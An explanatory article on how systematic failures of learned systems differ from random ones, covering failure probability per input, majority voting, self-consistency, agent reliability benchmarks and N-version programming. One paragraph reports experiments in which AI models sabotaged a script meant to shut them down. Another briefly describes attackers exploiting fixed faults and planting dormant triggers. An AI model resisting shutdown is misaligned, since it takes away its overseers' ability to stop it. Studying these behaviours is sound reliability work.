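# Systematic failures of learned systems compared with random errors, and methods for detecting them

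## The difference between random and systematic failures

A learned system is a computer system whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Examples include the pedestrian detector in a driverless car and the large language models behind chatbots and coding agents. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) describes the model at the core of such a system as a mapping f from a space of inputs X to a space of outputs Y, which a learning algorithm constructs from examples. The mapping is usually wrong for some inputs.

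When a learned system fails at random, a second attempt at the same task would probably succeed. A systematic failure comes from something the system acquired in training, so it recurs whenever the same situation comes up. Running the system again, or taking a vote across several runs, therefore removes most random errors but not the systematic ones.

A *fault* is a defect in the system, such as a wrong rule that it has learned. A *failure* is an event in which the system's output or action is wrong. *Planning for Mistakes*, a textbook chapter on building products around machine learning, mentions image models that rely on the background of a photograph and so miss a cow on a beach. Such a model has the fault once training ends, but it fails only when it is given a photograph like that. A *random failure* varies by chance when the same system is given the same input again. A *systematic failure*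 recurs whenever certain conditions hold, because the design or the training causes it.

### The words in safety engineering

The terms "random failure" and "systematic failure" come from functional safety, the engineering of equipment whose malfunction can hurt people. The field's central standard is the International Electrotechnical Commission's IEC 61508. Its 2010 edition defines a random hardware failure as one that occurs at a random time and results from the hardware degrading. A systematic failure is "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause", and only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures or the like will eliminate it. The notes to the definition add that repair without modification usually leaves the cause in place, and that an engineer can induce the failure by simulating its cause. Under the standard, every failure of a safety-related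 system is either random or systematic. In *Systematic and random error in systems*, a mailing-list post that reproduces both definitions, Ladkin (2018) points out that "random" here means that equipment breaks, which is narrower than its meaning in statistics.

A trained model is a set of stored numbers, so it does not wear out, though the chips running it can break. Any failure that originates in the model is therefore systematic under IEC 61508. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) takes this view of software in general, and argues that the failure-rate methods used in hardware safety are even less suited to machine-learning models. Much of the standard's description applies to these models. Restarting the server corresponds to repair without modification, retraining on better data to a change of design, and presenting the offending input again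 to simulating the cause.

The IEC 61508 categories fit language models poorly in one respect. A language model usually produces text by drawing each token (a word or piece of a word) at random from a weighted list of candidates. An unlucky draw can give a wrong answer without anything having degraded, so under IEC 61508 the failure counts as systematic, even though the next attempt may be correct. For learned systems, it is more useful to call a failure systematic only if it recurs when the input is repeated, which makes an unlucky draw a random failure.

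### Two systems with the same score

Repetition is something one can measure. For a particular input x, let θ(x) be the probability that the system fails on x, taken over repeated runs. (The symbol comes from research on separately written programs, where, as in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, it stands for the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on x.) If Q(x) is the frequency with which x turns up in use, the average failure rate is

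p = Σ Q(x) θ(x), summed over all inputs x.

Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, use the probability of success on each task, rather than failure. In their small example, an agent meets one task 75% of the time and succeeds at it with probability 0.2, and meets another 25% of the time and succeeds with probability 0.8. Its overall success rate is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35. One can't recover the two success probabilities from the overall rate alone.

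Two imaginary systems illustrate the loss. System A fails on 1% of trials whatever the input, while System B always fails on 1% of inputs and never on the rest.

| | System A | System B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| θ(x) | 0.01 on every input | 1 on 1% of inputs, 0 on the others |
| Average failure rate | 1% | 1% |
| Expected failures on 10,000 inputs, one run each | 100 | 100 |
| Expected failures when those 100 inputs run again | 1 | 100 |
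| Variance between runs on the same input | 0.0099 | 0 |
| Variance between inputs | 0 | 0.0099 |

If each input is run only once, the record of passes and failures is not enough to distinguish A from B, however many inputs are tested. Inspecting the failed inputs might reveal that B's have something in common. A more reliable method is the rerun test, which runs the failed inputs again under the same conditions. A will get about 99 of its 100 right, and B will get none.

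The last two rows of the table split the variance of a single pass-or-fail result, p(1 − p), into the average of θ(x)(1 − θ(x)), which is the variance between runs, and the variance of θ(x) across inputs. Milletarì and Kundu use the same split to work out how precise a benchmark score is. Running each input more times reduces only the error from variance between runs. If a tester runs 1,000 inputs ten times each, the standard error of the measured failure rate is about 0.1 percentage points for A and 0.3 for B. B's standard error would also be about 0.3 with one run per input.

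B's failures may also all affect the same few people, whereas A's are equally likely to affect anyone. *Planning for Mistakes* gives the example of a train whose obstacle detector is 99.99% accurate but consistently fails to detect wheelchair users.

Real systems fall between these extremes. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026) tested GPT-5.1 with tools four times on each question in a 200-question benchmark for AI agents that operate a scientific simulator. The model was wrong all four times on 40 questions, right all four times on 42, and inconsistent on the other 118. Some of those 40 are probably not fixed failures, because a model with θ(x) = 0.8 on a question has a 41% chance of getting it wrong in all four runs. With more runs, θ(x) does look like a stable property of a question. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) used 50 responses per question from Qwen3-8B on six benchmarks and split them at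 random into halves. Ranking the questions by how often the model got them right gave similar results in both halves, with a correlation of about 0.85 or higher on every benchmark.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter rerun test. The paper drew 15 more answers to each question that a language model had answered wrongly, and counted an error as self-consistent only if all 15 meant the same as the original wrong answer. (Fifteen failures in 15 tries put θ(x) above about 0.82 with 95% confidence.) On two sets of factual questions, larger models in the Qwen and Llama families made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. This suggests that scale mostly removed errors that a rerun would have exposed, though the models were of the 2024 generation and short factual questions are a narrow test.

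### Why a fixed fault looks like chance

An operator who reads only system B's log will see a failure on Tuesday, nothing until Friday, then two on Saturday, which looks exactly like A's log. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) explain why in *Modelling software design diversity*. "Systematic" describes how a fault turns into a failure, not the sequence of failures in use, which is random because nobody can predict which inputs will arrive. They picture a space of all possible demands on a program, with a region inside it that the program cannot handle. The probability of failure is the total probability of the demands in that region.

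Pai applies this sum to trained models. A model that no longer learns in use always gives the same response to the same image, so each response is systematically right or systematically wrong. Pai still assigns a failure probability to a runway-sign detector in an aircraft braking system and models its misses as random, because chance determines which images the detector receives.

Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, think this kind of reasoning misleads. In one of their examples, a program that mishandles 29 February is started on 1 March 2016, runs for 35,040 hours without a failure, and then fails on 29 February 2020. Another example is a program with a counter that overflows after 65,535 correct runs. Standards also differ on software failure rates. Aviation's DO-178C rejects them, while IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing of software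 in one part but states in the notes to its definitions that systematic failures cannot be accurately quantified.

The leap-day program shows that a failure rate measured over one stretch of inputs may be worthless for the next, though it does not show that arrivals are never random. Littlewood and colleagues require that test inputs represent the inputs in use. The rate is a property of a system and its surroundings together. A fails on 1% of trials anywhere, but B's rate stays at 1% only while the inputs it fails on make up 1% of those it receives. If B is used where they make up 10%, it fails 10% of the time, even though the system has not changed.

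### Hard cases

Suppose a language model gets a particular question wrong on 60% of tries. Each failure is random, in that the next try may succeed. But the 60% failure rate is a result of training, so it will be the same next month, in every copy of the model, and however many times the model is run. If the wrong tries all give the same answer, a majority vote over many tries will return that answer almost every time, so the random failure becomes systematic.

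A wrong answer can also change its details from run to run. A model asked for a court ruling in support of a claim that no court has ever upheld may invent a different ruling at each attempt. Every answer is still wrong, so θ(x) = 1 and the failure is systematic. Identifying such cases requires deciding what counts as a failure before checking whether it recurs. The test that Tan and colleagues use compares the answers with one another, so it would label this failure inconsistent. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of medical reasoning, compares final verdicts instead, and separately reports how often all attempts at a case agree on a wrong verdict.

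Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) argue in *An Investigation of Model Coherence* that incompatible answers need not be a sign of noise in the model, since the question may be ambiguous or the model may have no preference between the options. They count two responses as incompatible only if "no single agent could sincerely stand behind both", which excludes differences of wording. They cite experiments in which models often sabotaged a script that would have shut them down. Most of that resistance disappeared once the prompt made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the task, which suggests that different runs had interpreted an unclear instruction in different ways.

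When the operator sets the "temperature" to zero, the software stops drawing at random and takes the highest-scoring token at every step, so in principle every θ(x) becomes 0 or 1. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) explains that the same is true with sampling left on if one fixes the starting state of the random-number generator, the model, its context and the numerical details of the computation. Neither approach makes the model more reliable. The question it used to get wrong on 60% of tries now gets the same answer every time, whether that answer is right or wrong.

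In practice, a model's output may vary even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this to the way servers process several users' requests in one batch. Computers round their sums, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order depends on the size of the batch. When two tokens are nearly tied, that small difference can change which one is chosen, and the text diverges from there. In the Thinking Machines test, 1,000 runs of one prompt gave 80 different outputs on standard software, but only one output once the engineers had made the arithmetic independent of batch size. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026), a study of clinical AI agents, found that outputs repeated exactly when requests ran one at a time. With other traffic on the server, four of the twelve cases gave more than one output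 in 20 runs. The effect varies erratically with batch size. In an experiment in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a prompt's output changed from the 58th token onward in a batch of 8, but batches of 32 and 128 reproduced the original exactly.

The server in these tests is deterministic, so the same set of requests gives the same set of outputs. It looks random to each user because the outputs also depend on other users' traffic, which nobody recorded. Littlewood and colleagues note that a failure in ordinary software may likewise depend on what other programs on the machine are doing. For the leap-day program, θ(x) is about 1 in 1,461 if the description of the input omits the date, but if the date is included, θ(x) is 1 on 29 February and 0 on every other day. Testers will call the failure systematic if they rerun the failed input within the hour, but a glitch if they wait until March.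 AI agents have many such conditions, including retrieved documents, stored memory and live databases. Hydari and Iqbal recommend recording these and replaying them when a run has to be repeated.

The distinction is a matter of degree, since θ(x) can lie anywhere from 0 to 1, and it depends on what is held fixed. If even the date, the server load and the random-number state are held fixed, every failure is systematic, but if only the general type of task is, nearly every failure involves some chance. A sensible rule is to hold fixed whatever a proposed safeguard would leave unchanged. Running the same model again keeps the weights and the prompt fixed and varies only the random sampling, while using a second model also varies the weights.

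### Bias, variance and attackers

The statistical distinction between bias and variance resembles the one between systematic and random failures, but it is different. In the classical version, one imagines training a model many times, on different samples of data or from different random starts. Bias is the distance of the average prediction from the truth, and variance is the scatter of the individual models' predictions around that average. Because the randomness is in the training, a defect that one run produced but most others would have avoided adds to variance, even though people who use that one model encounter the same failure every time.

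In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) apply the division to a fixed model, averaging over repeated runs, which comes much closer to the contrast between A and B. They define error-incoherence as the share of total error that comes from variance. For answers scored right or wrong, with squared error, this share is Σθ(x)(1 − θ(x)) divided by Σθ(x), which is 0.99 for system A and 0 for system B. They took at least 30 samples per question for most tasks and found that the share rose as models reasoned for longer. Larger models had a lower share on easy questions, but on the hardest questions the share stayed level or rose with model size, though that trend was noisy.

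On this measure, a model that is wrong on one try in ten scores 0.9 and a model that is wrong on nine tries in ten scores 0.1, even though the two vary equally from run to run. Graham and colleagues report that the measure sometimes gives counterintuitive results, and that most conventional measures of consistency show the opposite trend on the same raw data. Researchers therefore still dispute whether larger models fail more randomly or more systematically, and part of the dispute is over what to measure.

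An attacker changes the distribution of inputs but not θ(x). Against system A, choosing inputs doesn't help, and causing a failure takes about 100 tries on average. Against system B, an attacker who finds one failing input can send it every time and raise the failure rate from 1% to 100%. *Planning for Mistakes* gives the example of a sticker on a station platform that a driverless train always mistakes for an obstacle. In this case, the attacker exploits a fault already in the model. Daniels and Tudor note that a malicious programmer can also plant a fault, with a trigger that may lie dormant for years. The resulting failure is also systematic, but the programmer can choose trigger conditions that testers are unlikely to meet by chance.

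## What repetition and voting can remove

The simplest remedy for an unreliable system is to run it again. How much that helps depends on whether there is a way to recognise a right answer. A programmer who asks a language model for code may have tests that the code must pass, and can discard every attempt that fails them. Testers call such a check an *oracle*. With a perfect oracle, n independent attempts at an input x all fail with probability θ(x)ⁿ. If θ(x) is 0.6, ten attempts reduce the failure rate to about 0.6%, and only inputs with θ(x) = 1 still fail however many attempts are made.

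Many tasks have no oracle. For example, a clinic that asks a model for a diagnosis cannot look up the right one. Users then have to compare the runs with one another, usually through a *majority vote*, which selects the output that more than half of the runs produce.

### Two out of three

Suppose that three runs each fail with probability p, and that the failures are independent, so that knowing one run failed does not change the chance that another fails. The vote goes wrong if at least two runs fail. Exactly two fail with probability 3p²(1 − p), because the one success can be any of the three runs, and all three fail with probability p³. The failure rate of the vote is therefore

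P₃ = 3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³.

For any odd number of runs n, the same reasoning gives the binomial formula

Pₙ = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k failed runs out of n. Both formulas count a vote as failed whenever the right answer lacks a majority, even if the wrong outputs differ from one another. They also assume that the component counting the votes never fails.

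A majority vote over three independent runs reduces a small failure rate p to roughly 3p², so the proportional reduction is largest when the system already fails rarely. The vote cuts a 10% failure rate to 2.8% and a 1% rate to 0.03%, but leaves a 50% rate unchanged.

System A fails on 1% of trials whatever the input. Voting reduces its failure rate to 0.0298% with three runs and to about 0.001% with five. System B always fails on the same 1% of inputs. On those inputs, every run fails and the vote is unanimous, so B's failure rate stays at 1% however many runs are used.

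Putting B's average rate of 1% into the formula would give 0.03% for B as well, which is wrong. One has to apply the formula to each input and then average the results:

failure rate of the vote = Σ Q(x) [3θ(x)² − 2θ(x)³], summed over all inputs x.

We can use this to work out cases between A and B. A system that fails 10% of the time on a tenth of its inputs, and never on the rest, also has an average failure rate of 1%. Taking the majority vote of three runs lowers that to 0.28%. If the system instead fails half the time on 2% of its inputs, and never on the rest, the average failure rate is 1% both with and without the vote.

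### Condorcet's theorem and its premises

The general result behind voting dates from 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, considered a group that chooses between two options by majority, where one option is right. Suppose the voters are independent and each has the same probability of being right. If that probability is greater than one half, a larger group (of odd size) is more likely to be right, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. If the probability is less than one half, adding voters makes the group less likely to be right, so a single voter does best.

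Repeated runs of one model on a single input are easy to make independent, because the software draws fresh random numbers for each run. When the input is itself chosen at random, the runs are still independent for system A but not for system B. If B fails once on such an input, the chance that a second run on it fails rises from 1% to 100%, because the input must be one of the bad ones. A mistake in something that all the runs read, such as an out-of-date document, has the same effect. If the operator sets the temperature to zero, the runs are nearly identical, so a thousand votes provide little more information than one.

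The runs vote on a single input, so the premise that each voter is right more often than not must hold for that input, which means θ(x) must be below one half. Most useful models meet this condition on average, but they can still fail to meet it on some inputs. A model that scores 90% on a benchmark could fail to meet it on 10% of the questions by always getting those wrong, or on nearly 20% by getting them wrong slightly more than half the time.

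Majority voting reduces errors faster the further the single-run failure rate θ(x) is below one half. Getting the vote's failure rate on an input below 1% takes five runs if θ(x) is 0.1, about 130 if it is 0.4, and about 13,500 if it is 0.49, so voting is impractical when θ(x) is just below one half.

Condorcet's restriction to two options is stricter than necessary. Voting systems for language models usually return the most common answer, even if fewer than half of the runs gave it. The right answer can then win with 40% of the votes, as long as no single wrong answer gets more.

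### When a wrong answer is the most common

In the earlier example of a question that a model gets wrong on 60% of tries, whether voting helps depends on how the wrong answers are distributed. If every wrong try gives the same answer, a majority vote over three tries raises the failure rate to 3(0.6)² − 2(0.6)³ = 0.648, and a vote over five raises it to 0.683. If the wrong tries divide evenly among three answers, each has a 20% share against 40% for the right one, and voting lowers the failure rate. The table gives the failure rate in both cases, with ties broken at random.

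| Number of votes | One repeated wrong answer | Three wrong answers, equally common |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 3 | 0.648 | 0.552 |
| 5 | 0.683 | 0.491 |
| 101 | about 0.98 | about 0.01 |

θ(x) alone does not determine the effect of voting, because with enough votes the system returns whichever answer is most common. The failure rate on that input then goes to 0 if that answer is correct and to 1 if it is wrong.

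In 2022, Wang and colleagues applied this kind of voting to language models and called it *self-consistency*. The model works through a problem several times, writing out its reasoning each time, and the system returns the most common final answer. The method improved the results of PaLM-540B, a large Google model. Google later used a vote over 32 calls to reach a record score for Gemini Ultra on MMLU, a benchmark of general knowledge.

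Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, recount that history and then test whether more votes keep helping. They ran GPT-3.5 on four sets of multiple-choice questions and found that accuracy often rose at first and then fell as the number of calls grew. On 500 claims from a fact-checking benchmark, the decline appeared within the tested range of 2 to 1,000 calls. Accuracy rose steadily with more calls on questions where the model's most common answer was right, and fell steadily where it was wrong. On one claim, the model gave the right verdict 34% of the time and one wrong verdict 56% of the time, so the right verdict would win a vote of 100 calls only about 1% of the time.

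As the number of votes grows, accuracy can rise and then fall. Suppose every question has two possible answers, and the model has a 0.85 probability of answering correctly on 60% of the questions and a 0.4 probability on the other 40%. One call gives an accuracy of 67.0%. A majority vote over three calls gives 70.4%, five give 71.1% and seven give 70.9%. With further calls, accuracy falls towards 60%, the share of questions on which the model is more likely to be right than wrong. The early votes help because they raise accuracy on the easier questions much faster than they lower it on the harder ones. Once the easier questions have almost no errors left to remove, the main effect of further votes is to lower accuracy on the harder questions.

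Chen and colleagues could predict the best number of calls for a whole set of questions from a small labelled sample, but that does not tell an operator whether more calls would help or hurt on a new question. GPT-3.5 is also an old model, and newer ones get many of the same questions right nearly every time. But the mechanism is simple arithmetic and applies to any model whose most common answer to some questions is wrong.

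### Voting at every step

Voting on finished attempts can fail in a long task because almost none of the attempts are correct. A model that makes a mistake on 1% of steps completes 100 steps without a mistake 37% of the time, but completes 1,000 steps without one only about once in 23,000 attempts. Taking three votes at every step cuts the error rate per step to 0.03%, which raises the chance of finishing without a mistake to 97% for 100 steps and 74% for 1,000.

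*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach much further. Its system, MAKER, solves the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves (2²⁰ − 1). For every move, MAKER makes separate calls to gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model. Each call supplies the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position, and the model returns the next move and the resulting position.

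MAKER does not fix the number of votes in advance. It keeps sampling until one answer leads every other by k votes. If the model chooses between the right answer and a single wrong one, the chance that the wrong one wins is

θᵏ / (θᵏ + (1 − θ)ᵏ).

With θ = 0.001 and MAKER's lead of k = 3, the chance of an error at each step is about one in a billion. Over a million steps, the chance of any error is about one in a thousand, whereas a single call per step would produce about a thousand errors. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so even far longer tasks would need few extra votes per step.

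MAKER completed the puzzle without an error. This required the model's mistakes to be mostly random, like system A's. The team had checked this beforehand by running the model twice on the same 10,000 randomly chosen steps, and no step went wrong in both runs.

The mistakes were not perfectly random, however. A uniform error rate would have made the first two votes both wrong on one or two steps at most, but the team counted many more such steps when the software accepted very long responses and repaired badly formatted ones. Very long responses were wrong about 10% of the time, against roughly 0.1% for shorter ones. MAKER therefore discards any response that is badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, and draws another. This barely changed the average error rate, since long responses were rare, but it greatly reduced the number of steps on which both of the first two votes were wrong.

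One step, number 10,241, still took 18 votes to settle, far more than any other. In the sample responses that Meyerson and colleagues print, the model sometimes read the list of disks on one peg from the wrong end, mistook disk 14 for the top disk when the top disk was disk 2, and moved disk 13 onto that peg. Two wrong responses chose this illegal move but wrote down the resulting position differently, so MAKER counted them as different answers. The right answer was the most common, and its lead kept growing when the team drew more samples after the vote had ended. If the model had made the same mistake on 60% of tries and written it down the same way each time, the wrong move would have won the vote 77% of the time and ruined the run.

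The puzzle suits voting well. The steps are small and similar, each has one right answer that the software can match exactly, and the prompt supplies the strategy. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish devising a plan from carrying it out, and mainly tested the latter. In a smaller experiment, the model also had to break the problem down itself, with votes on how to split it and how to combine the parts. Accuracy at multiplying two five-digit numbers rose to 100% as the number of votes increased. But multiplication also has an exact answer, and voting is harder to apply to a task such as drafting a contract, where two good attempts seldom match.

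### Unanimous and wrong

Operators also use agreement between runs as a sign of confidence. A cautious operator will send a question to a person if the model gives ten different answers, but will probably accept an answer that the model gives ten times. This works only when errors are inconsistent. Tan and colleagues used their rerun test to separate self-consistent errors from inconsistent ones, and also measured how well various methods detect each kind.

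One method, semantic entropy, samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning and measures how widely they spread across the groups. Each method's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing scores 0.5. On science questions answered by Llama 3.1 8B, semantic entropy scored 0.88 for inconsistent errors and 0.46 for self-consistent ones. On trivia questions, the scores were 0.92 and 0.52. The test used equal numbers of both kinds of error, so the gap does not come from one being rarer.

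Methods that do not count votes also did worse on self-consistent errors, though the drop was smaller. On the science questions, asking Llama whether its own answer was true scored 0.76 for inconsistent errors and 0.63 for self-consistent ones. A small classifier trained on the model's internal activity, using questions from the same set, scored 0.92 and 0.79. The model's internal activity therefore contains some information about the error even when its answers never vary, but that information is harder to extract.

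Tan and colleagues suggest that such errors may come from common misconceptions in the training data or from later stages of training, but they did not test either explanation. Which errors fall into their category also depends on the sampling temperature. They used 0.5, and a higher temperature would probably break the unanimity on some questions. That would make the uncertainty easier to see, but voting would correct the error only if the right answer became the most common.

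### How much of the error is random

The random share of error in current models varies with the model and the task. Studies of AI agents, which run each task several times, give some idea of the range. *AgentLens* (2026) ran GLM-5.1 five times on each of 32 combinations of task and simulated user in a benchmark for coding agents. The agent passed 15 combinations every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16. Nearly all of its failures were on combinations that it passed on other runs. The benchmark's developers had picked GLM-5.1 because it was unsteady enough to expose variation between runs, so other models would probably vary less.

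The balance was more even in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, by Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026). They ran an agent based on GPT-5 ten times on each task in OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday desktop computer tasks. The agent completed about 78% of the tasks at least once but only about 36% every time, so it never completed 22% and had mixed results on 42%. In a separate test with three runs per task, the same agent failed about 42% of the time. Taking the two tests together, about half of its failures were on tasks that it never completed in ten tries. On the mixed tasks, it failed a little under half the time on average, close to the 50% rate at which a majority vote makes no difference. Individual tasks presumably lie well above or below that average, so voting would reduce failures on some and increase them on others.

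With only a few runs per task, it is hard to tell which tasks voting would help. If the true failure rate on a task is 0.4, most of five runs will fail 32% of the time, wrongly suggesting that voting would do harm. Reducing that risk to 5% takes about 65 runs. Most studies of agents use between three and ten, since each run costs money.

The broadest recent survey is *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). It tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 tasks that call for web browsing and handling files and 26 that simulate customer service for an airline. Each model attempted every task five times. The survey measured *outcome consistency* by computing (2s − 1)² for each task, where s is the share of runs that succeeded, and averaging the results over tasks. Consistency was low for all the models, and smaller models were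 often at least as consistent as larger ones. The survey set the temperature to zero wherever a model allowed it, so for those models the variation came from sources other than deliberate sampling.

Outcome consistency does not measure whether the agent was consistently right. A task the agent fails in all five runs scores 1, the same as a task it completes in all five, so an agent too weak to complete anything would get a perfect score. The measure also gives the same score to success rates of 40% and 60%, although a vote lowers the first and raises the second.

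*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) runs each task five times and splits the variance in the same way as Milletarì and Kundu. It measures the share of variance between tasks, which is high when results repeat across runs, whether they are good or bad. It first discards runs that failed because of the infrastructure, such as when the account ran out of credit or the agent's virtual machine died. Otherwise, intermittent infrastructure failures would make the model look more random than it is.

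Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as the share of total error that comes from variance. Because it measures only errors, it doesn't reward an agent for consistent success. But it differs from the share of error that voting can remove, as two more imaginary systems show. C fails on 40% of tries at every input and D on 60%, and each system's wrong answer to a given input is always the same.

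| | System A | System B | System C | System D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average failure rate | 1% | 1% | 40% | 60% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.96 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Between-task share of variance | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Error-incoherence | 0.99 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Inputs solved at least once in ten runs | 100% | 99% | 99.99% | 99.4% |
| Inputs solved in all ten runs | 90% | 99% | 0.6% | 0.01% |
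| Failure rate after very many votes | 0% | 1% | 0% | 100% |

Outcome consistency and the between-task share are the same for C and D, yet voting makes C perfect and D always wrong. By the error-incoherence measure, 40% of D's error is due to variance, but voting removes none of it. The figure for inputs solved at least once is useful to someone with an oracle to pick out the successful run. Predicting the effect of a vote requires the whole distribution of answers on each input, including what the wrong answers were as well as how many there were.

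Hägele and colleagues also tested averaging on 320 responses from OpenAI's o4-mini to each question in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Each response gave a probability for every option, and they averaged these probabilities over groups of up to 32 responses. The variance between groups fell in inverse proportion to group size, but the bias stayed the same. If the model favours a wrong option 60 to 40, averaging the probabilities from many responses preserves that split, whereas a vote reports the wrong option without showing how close it was.

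Rerunning the same prompt would not remove all of the variance the team measured. For GPQA and MMLU, they used ten sets of worked examples in the prompt and took three samples with each. Part of the variance therefore comes from how the model responds to a particular set of examples, and that response may be the same every time. An operator who always uses one prompt would experience that part as a systematic failure, and would have to vary the prompt to average it out.

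Averaging also requires that the operator be able to discard attempts. Hägele and colleagues point out that an agent acting in the world usually cannot reset the world between attempts. An operator can generate five drafts of an email and send the most common version, but cannot take back emails already sent. For actions with lasting effects, the vote has to come before the action, as in MAKER, or the attempts have to run in a copy of the environment.

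Attempts to remove the randomness have had mixed results. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues ran three smaller agents at temperature zero, with arithmetic that did not depend on the server's load. The share of tasks completed in all three runs rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for one agent and from 15.2% to 20.5% for another, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for the third. Each agent still completed some tasks in one run but not in another, so sampling was not the only source of variation.

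Changing the task description had a more consistent effect. When the team rewrote the instructions to state what the benchmark's grading script checks for, the GPT-5 agent's success rate on a single run rose from 57.6% to 68.1%. With the original instructions and up to five retries after a failure, it reached 64.5%. Another model, Kimi, gained more from the retries than from the rewritten instructions. Much of the GPT-5 agent's apparent unreliability came from ambiguous instructions, which repeating the task did not change.

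## Why separately written programs fail on the same inputs

Rerunning a system cannot correct errors that every run makes, but voting between systems built by different teams might. System B always fails on the same 1% of inputs. Suppose two other teams build systems that each fail on a different 1%. When one of the three fails, the other two will nearly always be right and will outvote it.

*N-version programming* applies this idea to conventional software. Several programmers or teams write programs from the same specification (a statement of what the program must do) without discussing the work with each other. The programs then run on the same inputs, and a vote decides the output. L. Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed the method in the late 1970s. Much of the evidence on whether separately written programs fail on different inputs comes from experiments with this method, first with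 human programmers and recently with AI coding agents.

### The argument for N-version programming

The argument has four steps:

1. Each program fails on a small share p of inputs, because of faults that its programmers left in it.
2. The programmers work separately, so no team's mistakes influence another's.
3. The programs therefore fail independently.
4. A majority vote of three programs then fails on only about 3p² of inputs.

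The vote formula is valid only if the programs fail independently, and it is doubtful that writing them separately ensures this. Two programmers who have never met can both forget that 1900 was not a leap year, and so write programs that fail on the same dates.

Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) describes proposals that relied on separately written programs failing independently. Some advocates argued that each program could be less reliable than a single program would have to be, because voting would compensate for the failures of individual programs. Others proposed testing two programs by running both on huge numbers of inputs and checking only that their outputs agreed, so that nobody had to work out the right answers. One suggested buying the programs by mail order from hobbyists.

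The method was also used in practice. On the Airbus A310, two separately written programs controlled the slats and flaps on the wings, and the system disconnected itself if they disagreed. Swedish State Railways used pairs of programs around Gothenburg, and the signals turned red if the two programs disagreed. Neither safeguard works if both programs give the same wrong output.

### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

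Knight and Leveson asked students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, to each write a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program receives up to 100 radar echoes as points on a plane. It checks 15 conditions, most of them geometric, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and then decides whether to launch an interceptor. An earlier experiment had exposed ambiguities in the specification, so Knight and Leveson rewrote it. They told the students not to discuss the project with each other and answered questions by email.

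Each of the 27 programs had to pass a different set of 200 random tests before entering the experiment, since a common set might have filtered out the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on one million random inputs and, for each input, compared each program's 241 true-or-false results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests. Each input represented an unusual radar event. If such events occurred every ten minutes, the million inputs would correspond to about 20 years of use.

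Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1% of the total. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs.

The number to expect under independence follows from the programs' separate failure rates. If program i fails at rate pᵢ, the chance that no program fails on a given input is

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇).

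The chance that exactly one fails is P₁ = P₀ Σ pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ), and the chance that two or more fail is 1 − P₀ − P₁. At the measured rates, independent failures would produce about 126 inputs in a million on which two or more programs fail, with a standard deviation of about 11. The actual count was 100.51 standard deviations higher, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

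Chance is an even less likely explanation when three or more programs fail on the same input. If the programs failed independently at the same rates, this would happen on about one input in two million. It happened on 704 of one million inputs, and on two of those, eight programs failed.

About half of the 45 faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. One of these concerned whether three points lie on a straight line. A programmer can check this by measuring the angle at one of the points, which is 0° if that point is at the end of the line and 180° if it is in the middle. More than one student forgot the 180° case. The mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

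Four students made a different mistake, comparing the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but these programs compared numbers only to a limited precision, so borderline cases came out differently. The mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program, but it caused two or more programs to fail together on only eight inputs. Counting the mistakes that programs share is therefore a poor way to estimate how often they fail together.

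### The dispute over the result

Avizienis and three of his former students at the University of California, Los Angeles criticised the experiment for years. Avizienis had described the claim that independent programming makes similar errors unlikely as the method's "fundamental conjecture". After the experiment, he argued that a more rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted. Knight and Leveson answered the objections one at a time in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

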